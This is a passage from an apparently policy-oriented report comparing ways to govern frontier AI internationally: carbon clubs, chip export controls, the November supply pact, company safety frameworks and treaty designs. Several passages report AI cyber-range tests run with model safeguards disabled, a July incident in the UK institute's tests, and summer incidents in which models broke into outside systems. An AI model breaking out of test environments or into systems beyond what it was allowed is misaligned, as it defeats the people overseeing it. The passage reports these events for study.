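| $50 | 36% | 5% secures over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Low rates achieve very little, and even 10% leaves some regions out |

The club fails at $100 because the cost of membership rises steeply with the carbon price while the cost of exclusion stays the same. A frontier AI club would face the same difficulty, since modest penalties might persuade a state to publish test results but not to give up a technology it expects to decide the balance of power.

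The model also leaves out retaliation. Nordhaus assumes governments first amend trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid countermeasures, so the club would itself depend on a broad agreement. Iverson (2024) proposes an easier version in which an inner group sets a high carbon price and other countries must match a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. In Iverson's model, the stable inner group is the United States and the EU, and the arrangement produces about a third of the ideal emissions cuts. That is 4.5 times the cuts countries would make without coordination, but it requires American membership.

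### Europe's carbon border charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is close to Nordhaus's club, which nobody has built. It charges importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen for the emissions from making those goods. Nordhaus expected few countries to join in response to charges of this type, because they apply only to the carbon in traded goods and most emissions come from things that are not traded.

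CBAM's full phase began in January 2026, though no importer has yet paid. Certificates for 2026 imports go on sale on 1 February 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). A consultant at EY says the European and British charges are already changing where steel goes (quoted in Silva, 2026, *UK and EU carbon border rules reshape steel trade flows*).

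The charge has had most influence on countries that depend on the European market. Importers can deduct a carbon price that the producer has already paid abroad, and the rules explicitly recognise Turkey's new emissions trading system (Haas 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). Norway and Iceland will apply the charge themselves from January 2027 (Silva 2026, *EU to extend CBAM to Norway and Iceland from 2027*). Britain and the EU have agreed to link their carbon markets and exempt each other's goods, but British steelmakers object to exempting European steel a year before the EU exempts theirs (Haas 2026, *UK Steel urges government to reverse early CBAM exemption*).

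China has much less to lose. Neder (2026) calculates in *A guide to the EU CBAM* that the Chinese exports covered by the charge are 0.8% of the country's flat steel production. When the charge reaches its full rate in 2034, these exports would incur about €1.4 billion a year in fees if they were as polluting as the Chinese average. If China sent Europe only its cleanest products, the fees would fall to €303 million, and Chinese exporters would make a net gain of €147 million because the charge also raises prices in Europe. China could do this without making the rest of its steel any cleaner.

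On 1 December the EU's governments and parliament provisionally agreed to extend the system to 417 more products, made largely of steel or aluminium, from 2028, and to give the European Commission more ways to act against abuse. Daily Maverick's *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reports that the deal also allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances", and importers will presumably ask for them.

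Many developing countries regard the charge as unfair. India and South Africa have repeatedly complained that Europe imposed it unilaterally, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), which also argues that countries with cheap renewable power could gain from it. C2ES (2026), an American climate think tank, records that the 2025 climate summit opened a three-year dialogue on trade. In Antalya a year later, Chatterjee and Kung report, many developing countries complained that the proposed pact did too little about trade measures like this one. They were still willing to adopt the pact, so the border charge did not cause its collapse, though the charge did add to the distrust. A club has to weigh that distrust against the countries it recruits.

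### What states can withhold from AI developers

Governments have several ways to put pressure on a foreign developer without a treaty:

| Tool | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses | How developers escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions for selling in a market | Everyone who sells there | Laboratories that sell elsewhere, unreleased models, armies | Leave the market, or publish weights that users run themselves |
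| Controls on AI chips | Developers that need foreign chips | States that make their own | Front companies, resale through third countries, renting abroad |
| Controls on chip-making machines | Countries that want to make advanced chips | Countries that already have the machines | Stockpiling, getting more out of older machines, building new ones at home |
| Rules for cloud providers | Developers that rent their computers | Developers that own them | Providers in countries without such rules |
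| Liability and insurance | Companies with assets that a court can seize | Governments, most foreign companies | Subsidiaries with few assets, or bankruptcy |
| Government procurement | Companies that want public contracts | Companies that live off consumers | A separate, compliant product for the government |

Exclusion from a market usually costs a company more than a fine. For a hypothetical company that earns $20 billion a year, a fifth of it in Europe, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million, while a sales ban would cost $4 billion every year. But a sales ban doesn't stop a company from training models. Italy's privacy regulator ordered a block on DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Italians could still download the model's weights, and DeepSeek kept building new models in China.

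Cloud rules would close a large gap in chip controls, since a company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent one. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres in Southeast Asia. Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, would have required American cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers, and Belfield wanted to build on that requirement.

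Liability works best for harms that a company could afford. If a company worth $100 billion causes a disaster that costs $1 trillion, its victims can recover at most a tenth of their losses, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little incentive to be careful. Insurers could restore some of that incentive by inspecting their customers and charging careless ones more. In late 2025, however, several American insurers were asking regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary company policies.

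Governments can use procurement to encourage caution in AI companies, but they can also use it to punish the kind of restraint that a safety club would reward. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not lift its ban on using them for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

### Chips as the main lever

Chips are the closest match to Ostrom's canal, because a few suppliers control something that every frontier developer needs. Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and come only from the Dutch company ASML. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell these machines to China. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes ASML as a bottleneck, and argues that Europe weakens its bargaining power by lacking a cohesive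 semiconductor policy.

Export controls have had a large effect on China. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, has to make Huawei's AI chips with older machines, which takes more steps and ruins more chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's AI chips would provide about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 4% in 2026.

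But a small share of a very large industry can still be dangerous. Huawei's main chip of 2025 had about four fifths of the peak speed of an H100, so 200,000 of them would match 160,000 H100s. Completing a training run of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days takes 320,000 H100s. At the same efficiency, the Huawei chips could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ in that time, which is five times California's threshold. In practice, Huawei sells to many customers, who use most of the chips to run existing models, and big clusters of its chips have been less reliable. A determined government could still gather enough of them in one place for one large run. DeepSeek's R1 needed about a hundredth as much computing as a run of 5 × 10²⁶.

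Smuggling adds to China's supply of AI chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into the country in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. On 8 December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Front companies have also deceived manufacturers. An intermediary ordered more than two million pieces of silicon from TSMC that ended up with Huawei, which American rules barred TSMC from supplying.

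Chip controls therefore slow Chinese developers and are one reason they trail American ones. They also raise the cost of every large project. They would work far better against a country with no chip industry. A developer in the Gulf or in Southeast Asia would need years to replace its American suppliers, and smuggling enough chips for a frontier data centre would be hard to hide.

Chip controls also lack the feature that made Nordhaus's tariffs credible, which is that a small tariff benefits the country that charges it. A government that bans chip sales hurts its own companies. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in early 2025 after Washington stopped sales of a chip the company had designed for China. Such losses give the industry a strong reason to lobby against the controls. On the day of the smuggling announcement, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, one of the chips in the case, to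 approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced strict export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and chip-making equipment. Chinese refineries process most of the world's supply. Within weeks each side had suspended some of its measures for a year, including a US rule that would have extended export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Nordhaus's assumption of no retaliation is therefore a poor guide to a dispute over AI between these two countries.

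### The November supply pact

In mid-November 2026 the United States and a group of partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply chains that are exposed to China. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report based on an interview with an American official, counts nine governments in all. A Thai summary of the interview on the news site RYT9 lists the eight partners as Japan, Australia, Israel, Britain, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and says Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) already counts ten governments.

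The pact belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure. According to ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025 and 25 had done so by August 2026. This is fast growth for a club, and members can expect investment and easier cooperation with American suppliers.

The pact has little force so far. It sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Taiwan and the Netherlands were not among the eight partners named at first, although they are home to TSMC and ASML, the two suppliers China would find hardest to replace. Both governments already cooperate with American controls by other means, so their initial absence weakens the pact more on paper than in practice.

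The larger problem for AI safety is that members do not appear to have promised to test models, limit training or report accidents. None of the published accounts mentions such a commitment. The states with the strongest lever over AI development have organised themselves around supply security, and many of them were among the nearly three dozen countries that signed a separate Pax Silica declaration in June. That declaration commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, as MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports. A later American government could attach safety conditions to the partnership, but it would first have to reverse the partnership's position.

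### Leverage or pretext

Supporters of chip controls argue that China will not accept limits on frontier AI merely because other countries ask. Without leverage, Beijing would be free to refuse a safety agreement and try to catch up. The controls would let the United States offer chips in exchange for inspections, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers peaceful nuclear technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons. Supporters add that the controls reduce the number of developers near the frontier, which makes any later agreement easier to negotiate. They favor using this leverage early because it weakens as Chinese factories improve.

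Critics reply that Beijing has good reason to see safety as an excuse. Washington introduced the main chip controls in October 2022 to hold back China's armed forces and advanced computing, before frontier safety was an important part of its policy. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The November pact is openly about China. If the same governments now said they were withholding chips to make AI safe, Chinese officials would probably not believe them, and might take every other safety proposal less seriously. The controls also give China a reason to build a chip industry that no foreign government could cut off.

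Both arguments have merit, and the difference between them depends largely on whether a country can end the penalty by complying. In Nordhaus's club, a country that adopts the carbon price stops paying the tariff. Turkey's exporters will pay less at the European border because of the carbon price Turkey charges at home. But a Chinese company that adopted every safety practice in the EU's code, admitted outside testers and published its results would still face the same chip controls. As long as that is true, the controls can slow Chinese developers but cannot induce them to be careful.

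Washington could change this by publishing the conditions under which it would relax the controls, such as inspections of the data centres that receive the chips. This would face opposition at home, because many American politicians value the controls for preserving the American lead and would not give that up in exchange for better Chinese safety. It would also work only if the United States accepted similar inspections, since Beijing would otherwise be giving access without getting it in return. The H200 decision suggests that Washington is willing to trade chips for something, though in that case it asked for money.

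### Who could be stopped today

The American government could stop the leading American developers more easily than anyone else could. In June 2026, Anthropic obeyed the government's order to suspend foreign access to Mythos. No law specifically lets an official halt a training run, so a president would have to rely on emergency or national security powers, and the company could challenge their use in court. The EU could ban an American model from its market, but it could not stop the developer from training the next one in the United States.

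Only the Chinese government could stop DeepSeek, Alibaba or Huawei. The United States and its partners can make their work slower and more expensive, and other governments can keep their products out of shops and offices. But outside pressure would not end a project that Beijing had decided to protect, or a military project in either China or the United States.

Smaller developers are easier to stop. France and the EU have legal authority over Mistral AI. A new laboratory in a country without chip factories would need an American export licence, a foreign cloud provider or smuggled chips to get near the frontier, so the United States could probably block it without the host government's help. But nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has released them.

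In principle, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could also stop the American companies that lead the industry, because Nvidia designs chips but cannot make them without suppliers in those countries. But Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence, and ASML's machines contain American parts that Washington could withhold in response.

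## Whether there is time to learn from mistakes

No group of governments can make every developer careful, so safety depends heavily on how quickly people find out which rules work and replace the ones that don't. Supporters of polycentric governance see this kind of learning as its main strength, because many authorities can try different rules, compare the results and copy the best ones. Cole quotes Ostrom's remark that "without trial and error, learning cannot occur".

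This kind of learning works only if people can survive the errors, if they can compare the results, and if the problem changes slowly enough that a lesson from one place still applies when others adopt it. Survival matters most, because extra experiments improve the best result but also make a terrible one more likely. Suppose that each government's rule earns a quality score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely, and that any rule scoring below 5 leads to a disaster:

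| Separate rules tried | Expected score of the best rule | Chance that at least one leads to disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5% |
| 4 | 80 | 19% |
| 9 | 90 | 37% |

Having nine different rules is much better than having one if a disaster stays local and people can repair it, because everybody can copy the best rule, but it is more than seven times as dangerous if one disaster anywhere ruins everybody.

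### How solar auctions spread

Governments learned how to pay for solar power by trial and error. Under a feed-in tariff, such as the one Germany introduced in 2000, the government fixes a price and buys the power from whatever developers build. In an auction, it decides how much power it wants and buys from the lowest bidders. Britain ran auctions for renewable power in the 1990s, but developers bid so low that they built only about a third of the capacity they had won. Spain offered a tariff of more than 40 euro cents per kilowatt-hour and hoped for about 0.4 gigawatts of solar power. Developers built about 2.7 gigawatts in 2008 alone, which left electricity customers owing well over a billion euros a year.

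South Africa avoided both problems. It announced a feed-in tariff in 2009 but switched to auctions in 2011 and required bidders to put down a deposit. Officials offered so much capacity in the first round that bidders hardly had to compete, so the officials capped capacity in the second. The average solar price fell from about 2.76 rand per kilowatt-hour in 2011 to about 1 rand in 2013, partly because panels were getting cheaper everywhere. Germany tried auctions for large solar plants in 2015, and its average price fell from 9.2 cents to 4.3 cents in under three years. Six countries used auctions for renewable power in 2005, and at least 67 had done so by 2016.

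Spain's mistake was expensive, but the country could afford it. Anybody could compare prices per kilowatt-hour, and an auction design from 2011 was still useful in 2015. Even so, auctions took about a decade to spread widely, and other policies have taken longer. London began charging drivers to enter its centre in 2003, and Stockholm and Milan copied the charge within a few years. New York's mayor proposed one in 2007, but the state legislature blocked it, and charging did not start until January 2025.

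In *Fixing the Climate*, the legal scholar Charles Sabel and his co-author David Victor argue that governments should organise learning from mistakes deliberately, which they call experimentalist governance. Governments set a broad goal, let local officials and companies try different ways of reaching it, then compare the results, spread what works and revise the goal. Sabel and Victor describe the Paris Agreement as at best an umbrella for such experiments. Their model is the Montreal Protocol, under which committees of industry experts and officials examined each use of ozone-destroying chemicals. Companies had to switch to substitutes, with temporary exemptions for uses that had no good one, such as asthma inhalers.

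Battistoni asks in *We Need Political Not Technological Innovation* why the lessons of the Montreal Protocol have done so little for the climate in thirty years. One likely reason is that a few chemical companies made most of the ozone-destroying gases and could profit from selling the replacements, while the whole economy depends on fossil fuels. Like those gases, frontier AI has few producers, but nobody sells a harmless replacement for a more capable model. Montreal's local trials also took place under a binding treaty with deadlines, so the protocol supports combining such trials with a global agreement.

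### What companies learned from safety frameworks

Company safety frameworks spread much faster than solar auctions and became a legal duty in California about two years after Anthropic's first policy. The companies were also revising them. METR's *Published company policies*, a list kept by an American non-profit that tests AI models, has nine versions of Anthropic's policy, the latest from July 2026. The main changes at Anthropic and OpenAI were these:

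| Date | Framework | What it introduced |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | A promise to pause training if safeguards fell behind |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, trial version | Risk grades in four areas, including persuasion |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Clearer links between dangerous abilities and the safeguards they require, and up to six months between full tests instead of three |
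| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | No more grades for persuasion, and room to relax safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without them |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | A security standard that no longer covers some insiders with access to model weights |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | A split between Anthropic's own commitments and its advice to the industry, plus a safety roadmap and regular risk reports |

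Some of these changes look like learning and others like retreat, and a company that writes its own rules can call either a lesson. Anthropic narrowed its security standard about a week before it first had to apply that standard to a model. Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as the product of more than two years' experience. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that the company had turned an unconditional promise into a conditional one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that competitors may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

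Companies have also been slow to copy the best parts of each other's frameworks. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the 12 published frameworks and calculates that a company adopting every leading practice already in use elsewhere would score 54%, three times the median. The remaining points would require practices that no company has tried. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

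Few Chinese companies have adopted the practice. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six companies that had promised a framework in Seoul or later but had not published one, and three of them, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, are Chinese. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published one in July 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI.

The deeper problem is that nobody can compare how well different safety frameworks work. An energy ministry can see that an auction in one country bought power at half the price another country pays. No equivalent number shows which safety framework prevents more harm, so companies copy what is easy or what the law requires. Even test scores are hard to compare. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute limits how much text a model may process on each task so that it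 can compare models over time. This limit also makes the models look weaker than they are.

### How quickly hacking ability grew

The AI Security Institute's hacking tests show how fast the technology is changing. It uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10.

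The AI Security Institute spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and expected it to remain difficult for a long time. According to the abstract of the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), security experts reviewed the network's design, and the builders did not plant a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts in November, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 it completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

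The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. These are good reasons to doubt that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a well-defended company. They cast less doubt on the speed of change, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantages and still failed, and the April range had no defenders either.

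The institute also measures the hacking tasks that models can complete by how long they take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of these tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend. The estimate is rough because only six of the institute's tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

### Rules and models at different speeds

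| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| London's congestion charge to New York's | 22 years |
| Proposal of the EU AI Act to enforcement against general-purpose models | Just over 5 years |
| One round of Paris Agreement targets | 5 years |
| First company safety framework to the first law in force that requires one | 27 months |
| Building the British institute's hardest cyber range | 5 months |
| Models with downloadable weights matching older closed models at hacking | 4 to 7 months |
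| Doubling of the length of hacking tasks that models can complete | 4.7 months or less |

The figure for downloadable models comes from the AI Security Institute, which had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute warns that these models may take longer to match the latest jumps.

If a rule takes L months to spread and an ability doubles every D months, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) before the rule arrives. Safety frameworks took 27 months to become law. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, ability would grow by a factor of 2^(27/4.7), or about 54, in that time. The institute estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reliably complete hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. A model 54 times better on this measure could complete tasks that take an expert about 14 hours, and a rule that suits the first model may be useless for the second.

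Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used for the largest training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Even at 2.5-fold a year, it would grow almost a hundredfold in the five years between rounds of Paris Agreement targets, not counting gains from better algorithms. Governments that copied this cycle for AI would be comparing results from models that hardly anybody still used.

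### Where trial and error is safe

Reporting rules are a good subject for experiments. California and New York have already set different deadlines for incident reports. After a year or two, officials could compare how many useful reports each state received, and the state with the worse deadline could easily change it. They would first need a common definition of an incident, or the comparison would be of little use.

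Audits and liability rules can improve after mistakes. If company-appointed auditors kept missing problems that the EU's evaluators found in the same models, governments could stop relying on those auditors. Courts revise liability rules case by case. These corrections would come too late if the first serious mistake were a catastrophe.

For misuse, much depends on whether a developer can reverse a decision. A company that widens access in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos, can withdraw that access if customers abuse the model, but it cannot withdraw published weights. A country that tries out permissive rules on publishing weights therefore exposes other countries to the risk too, and if the model could help someone start a pandemic, those countries could not undo the result.

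Developers and testers have learned from small losses of control. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* shows that, after the July incident in its own cyber tests, the institute published changes to its security on 1 October and an investigation of the models' behaviour on 23 October, so other testers could use both within about three months. Airlines became safer in a similar way, by studying near misses. But the precautions that contain one model may fail against a more capable successor, and a serious enough failure could leave nobody able to correct it. Experiments with weaker models are useful for that reason, though nobody knows how capable a model can be before such experiments become unsafe.

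### Whether a treaty would learn any faster

Supporters of polycentric governance can reply that treaties are even slower. The Kyoto Protocol was agreed in 1997 but came into force only in 2005. Its 2012 amendment, which set new targets for 2013 to 2020, came into force on the last day of that period. Cole calls the UN's climate policy "remarkably resistant to change". If a global AI safety agreement set the wrong compute threshold, the mistake would apply everywhere, and nobody would have a different rule to compare it with.

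This is a strong objection to a treaty with fixed numbers, but governments can design treaties that are easier to correct. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers without ratifying the change. The new date binds every member about six months after formal notice. Six months is still longer than the institute's latest doubling time, so an AI agreement would probably have to let a technical body change thresholds faster.

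An agreement could also slow the technology down, which would give every authority more time to learn. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete doubled every 9.4 months instead of every 4.7, it would grow about sevenfold, rather than 54-fold, in the 27 months that safety frameworks took to become law. American developers could gain some of this time by slowing down together, but probably not much more than their seven-month lead.

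## Choosing between a treaty, many separate arrangements and a mix

An agreement to slow AI down would give people more time to learn from mistakes, but separate arrangements already achieve part of what an agreement would. A government choosing between them needs to know how large that part is.

### Scoring today's arrangements

| Job | Score in December 2026 | Main reason | Best score without a US–China agreement |
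|---|---|---|---|
| Common thresholds | Not done | The EU's compute trigger is a tenth of California's, and China uses neither | Partly done |
| Knowledge of who builds what | Partly done, near the bottom | Large developers that sell in Europe report their models, but projects kept at home or run by armies escape | Partly done |
| Independent checking | Partly done | Institutes test many models, usually by invitation, and China is outside their network | Partly done |
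| Restraint on every capable developer | Not done | Nobody can stop both American and Chinese projects | Partly done |
| Incident response | Partly done, near the bottom | Europe and California require reports, but governments are still planning how to share them | Partly done |
| Shared expertise | Partly done | The ten members of the institutes' network share methods and run joint tests | Done |

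Shared expertise is the only job that could reach "done" without an agreement between Washington and Beijing, because the other five need every state with a capable developer to take part. The last column also assumes some progress, since restraint would reach "partly done" only if Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found a similar pattern among governments that host no frontier developer. They looked for rules on assessing risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting incidents. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were binding. Outside the EU, none required developers to have their models evaluated, and almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on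 what it found. These counts do not measure how well the provisions work, but they suggest that governments copy the topics of each other's rules more readily than the duties those rules impose.

### A dangerous model in an outside country

Suppose a company in a mid-sized country has bought 26,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips under American export licences. The country has no law on AI developers and has not signed the Paris Declaration. The company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. It has no customers in Europe or the United States, and it plans to publish the model's weights in a month. Its staff then find that the model can break into well-defended company networks without human help.

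Under current arrangements, the staff don't have to tell anyone outside the company. American officials know where the chips went but not what they computed, and a site that draws 52 megawatts looks like an ordinary commercial data centre. A worried employee could write to the EU's AI Office, but the office has no power over a model until its developer offers it in Europe, and by then the weights would be public.

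The home government probably has neither the testers nor the legal power to examine the model, though the company could invite Britain's institute to do so. Only the home government could order a stop, perhaps under emergency powers. Washington could refuse to license more chips, but those already delivered would keep working. Nobody would have to warn other countries about the model, and China might first hear of it from the press. Today the outcome depends mostly on whether the company's managers choose to delay the release, invite testers and alert the makers of vulnerable software.

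A broad treaty would change this if the country had joined. Under the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues describe, an international network of testers would oversee any run above the threshold. If the treaty also required advance notice, the testers would know about the model about three months before it existed. They could examine it before release and order a pause, which the home government would enforce. The network could then warn every member while the weights were still private.

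The treaty could fail at several points. If negotiators had set the threshold at 10²⁷ to win over Washington and Beijing, the company's run would have been a fifth of the limit, and it would not have had to report it. The testers could miss the dangerous ability, or the home government could stall to protect its only AI company. The country might also have stayed out of the treaty. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a strict treaty whose members would restrict exports of advanced chips to non-members. Those restrictions would have stopped this company unless it had bought its chips earlier or from smugglers.

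A narrow accord would bind only the United States and China. They might agree to report large training runs to each other, admit inspectors, and withhold the weights of any model that fails a joint test. The accord alone would not cover a company in a third country, but it would help if both governments wrote the same conditions into their chip exports. The company's licence would then require it to report the run and admit a tester whom both governments trusted, perhaps Singapore's institute, and it could not avoid these conditions by switching to Chinese chips. If the model failed, Washington could tell Beijing through their incident channel, and both could press the company's home government to block the release. The Paris Declaration's signatories could spread the warning further.

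The accord would depend heavily on the motives of two governments. Their intelligence services might want a model that can break into defended networks, and two governments can keep a secret more easily than a hundred. The home country would also resent rules it had no part in writing. The channel is unfinished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that public statements left unclear who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

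The treaty and the accord with export conditions both improve on the present situation because each gives someone outside the company a right to know about the model before its release.

### The case for each position

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to compare one global body with many separate arrangements. A central body has more political power, and poorer states can take part without sending delegates to dozens of meetings. But it takes years to create, may get stuck with outdated rules, and usually has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Centralisation could improve or worsen coordination, and "forum shopping", in which governments choose whichever venue suits them, could be helpful or harmful. They concluded that a central body could be better or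 worse than separate arrangements, depending on how well it is designed.

In 2020 Cihon and colleagues recommended monitoring three things: whether the separate bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies work together, and whether they fill gaps without a central authority. As of 2026 the safety institutes work together, but France and Britain have endorsed both the Carolina Principles and the Paris Declaration, whose aims conflict. Cihon and colleagues also named AI-enabled cyberwarfare, and machines that outperform people at every task, as problems that international law did not clearly cover. No treaty limits either yet.

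Supporters of a patchwork also argue that it is sturdier than a central body because all its parts would have to fail at once. This is true where each part can do the whole job, as when several institutes test the same model. But when the aim is to restrain developers, one uncovered developer may be enough for the patchwork to fail.

Supporters of a regime complex want to strengthen the existing patchwork of arrangements. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) described global AI governance as strongly decentralised, with no core regulator. The newsletter noeticengines proposes compacts among small groups of states, technical standards, pacts between companies, and private meetings of scientists from rival countries, like the Pugwash Conferences of the Cold War. It also proposes faster exchange of incident reports, building on a scheme run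 by the American non-profit MITRE with more than 15 participating companies. Including companies and cities makes this approach a form of polycentric governance.

Their best argument is that willing groups can start now, and that voluntary practice can become law, as company safety frameworks did in about two years. Researchers disagree about how strong the Brussels effect is for AI. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views. In one, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documents only for Europe. In the other, the EU's code spreads worldwide because it requires safety measures in the model itself. The newsletter concedes that companies' incentives to regulate themselves are weak at best.

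Supporters of a treaty first argue that countries acting separately cannot effectively constrain a technology whose harms cross borders. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) uses this argument to support a system centred on the United Nations. The conference is based in Beijing, and contributors to the report include Alibaba and Tencent. *Keep the Future Human* would begin with the United States, China and other states that can make advanced chips, and give a new agency's compute limits legal force in each of them. It would use export limits to draw states in, while the Beijing report says export controls reduce the room for cooperation. A treaty would have to settle that dispute. It might also need weaker terms to attract wide membership. As Cihon and colleagues point out, negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that an American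 president could join without Senate approval, and the United States left anyway.

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht expects agreements made before a crisis to fail. Like Chatham House, he thinks the great powers have little reason to accept limits or verification. He also thinks governments change their minds about AI faster than diplomats can negotiate. Talks may begin with deepfakes and end with weapons, and the senior politicians who take over have little reason to respect the earlier compromises. Leicht thinks this nearly caused the EU AI Act to fail. He expects narrow deals made in emergencies, like the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, and wants experts to prepare short proposals that a crisis summit could adopt piece by piece.

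That fits the record of the past few years, but a loss of control of AI could leave nobody able to negotiate afterwards. A crisis summit can't quickly produce trained inspectors or a complete register of chips. The negotiators of the Iran deal could rely on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed since 1957. Emergency deals therefore need some institutions governments have built in advance.

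Opponents of new AI-specific rules hold that existing law is enough. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that Donald Trump intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", with the Justice Department as the main guardrail. The strongest arguments for this position are that hacking, fraud and making biological weapons are already crimes, that rules for today's models go out of date within months, and that compliance costs protect large companies from small ones. Some of the necessary institutions also exist. In the sample that Schwab and colleagues studied, four in five bodies governing general-purpose AI had mandates older than the technology. But prosecutors usually act after the harm, and prohibitions in the same sample covered how people use a system nearly four times as often as they covered its capabilities.

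Few people who hold these positions say what would change their minds. The middle column below lists evidence that should count against each position.

| Position | Evidence that should count against it | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the patchwork | After several more years, no binding rule covers both American and Chinese frontier developers | Safety frameworks are law in some American states, but not in federal or Chinese law |
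| Treaty first | Both powers restrain their developers through their own laws, or a signed treaty achieves as little as Kyoto | Neither has a law that says when officials must halt a project |
| Wait for a crisis | Both powers accept binding limits before a crisis, and the limits survive a change of government | They have agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, with no limits |
| No new rules | AI causes serious harm that existing law could neither prevent nor punish | Lawyers dispute whether even the EU AI Act covers the summer's incidents, in which models broke into outside systems |

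### A small core with a few binding limits

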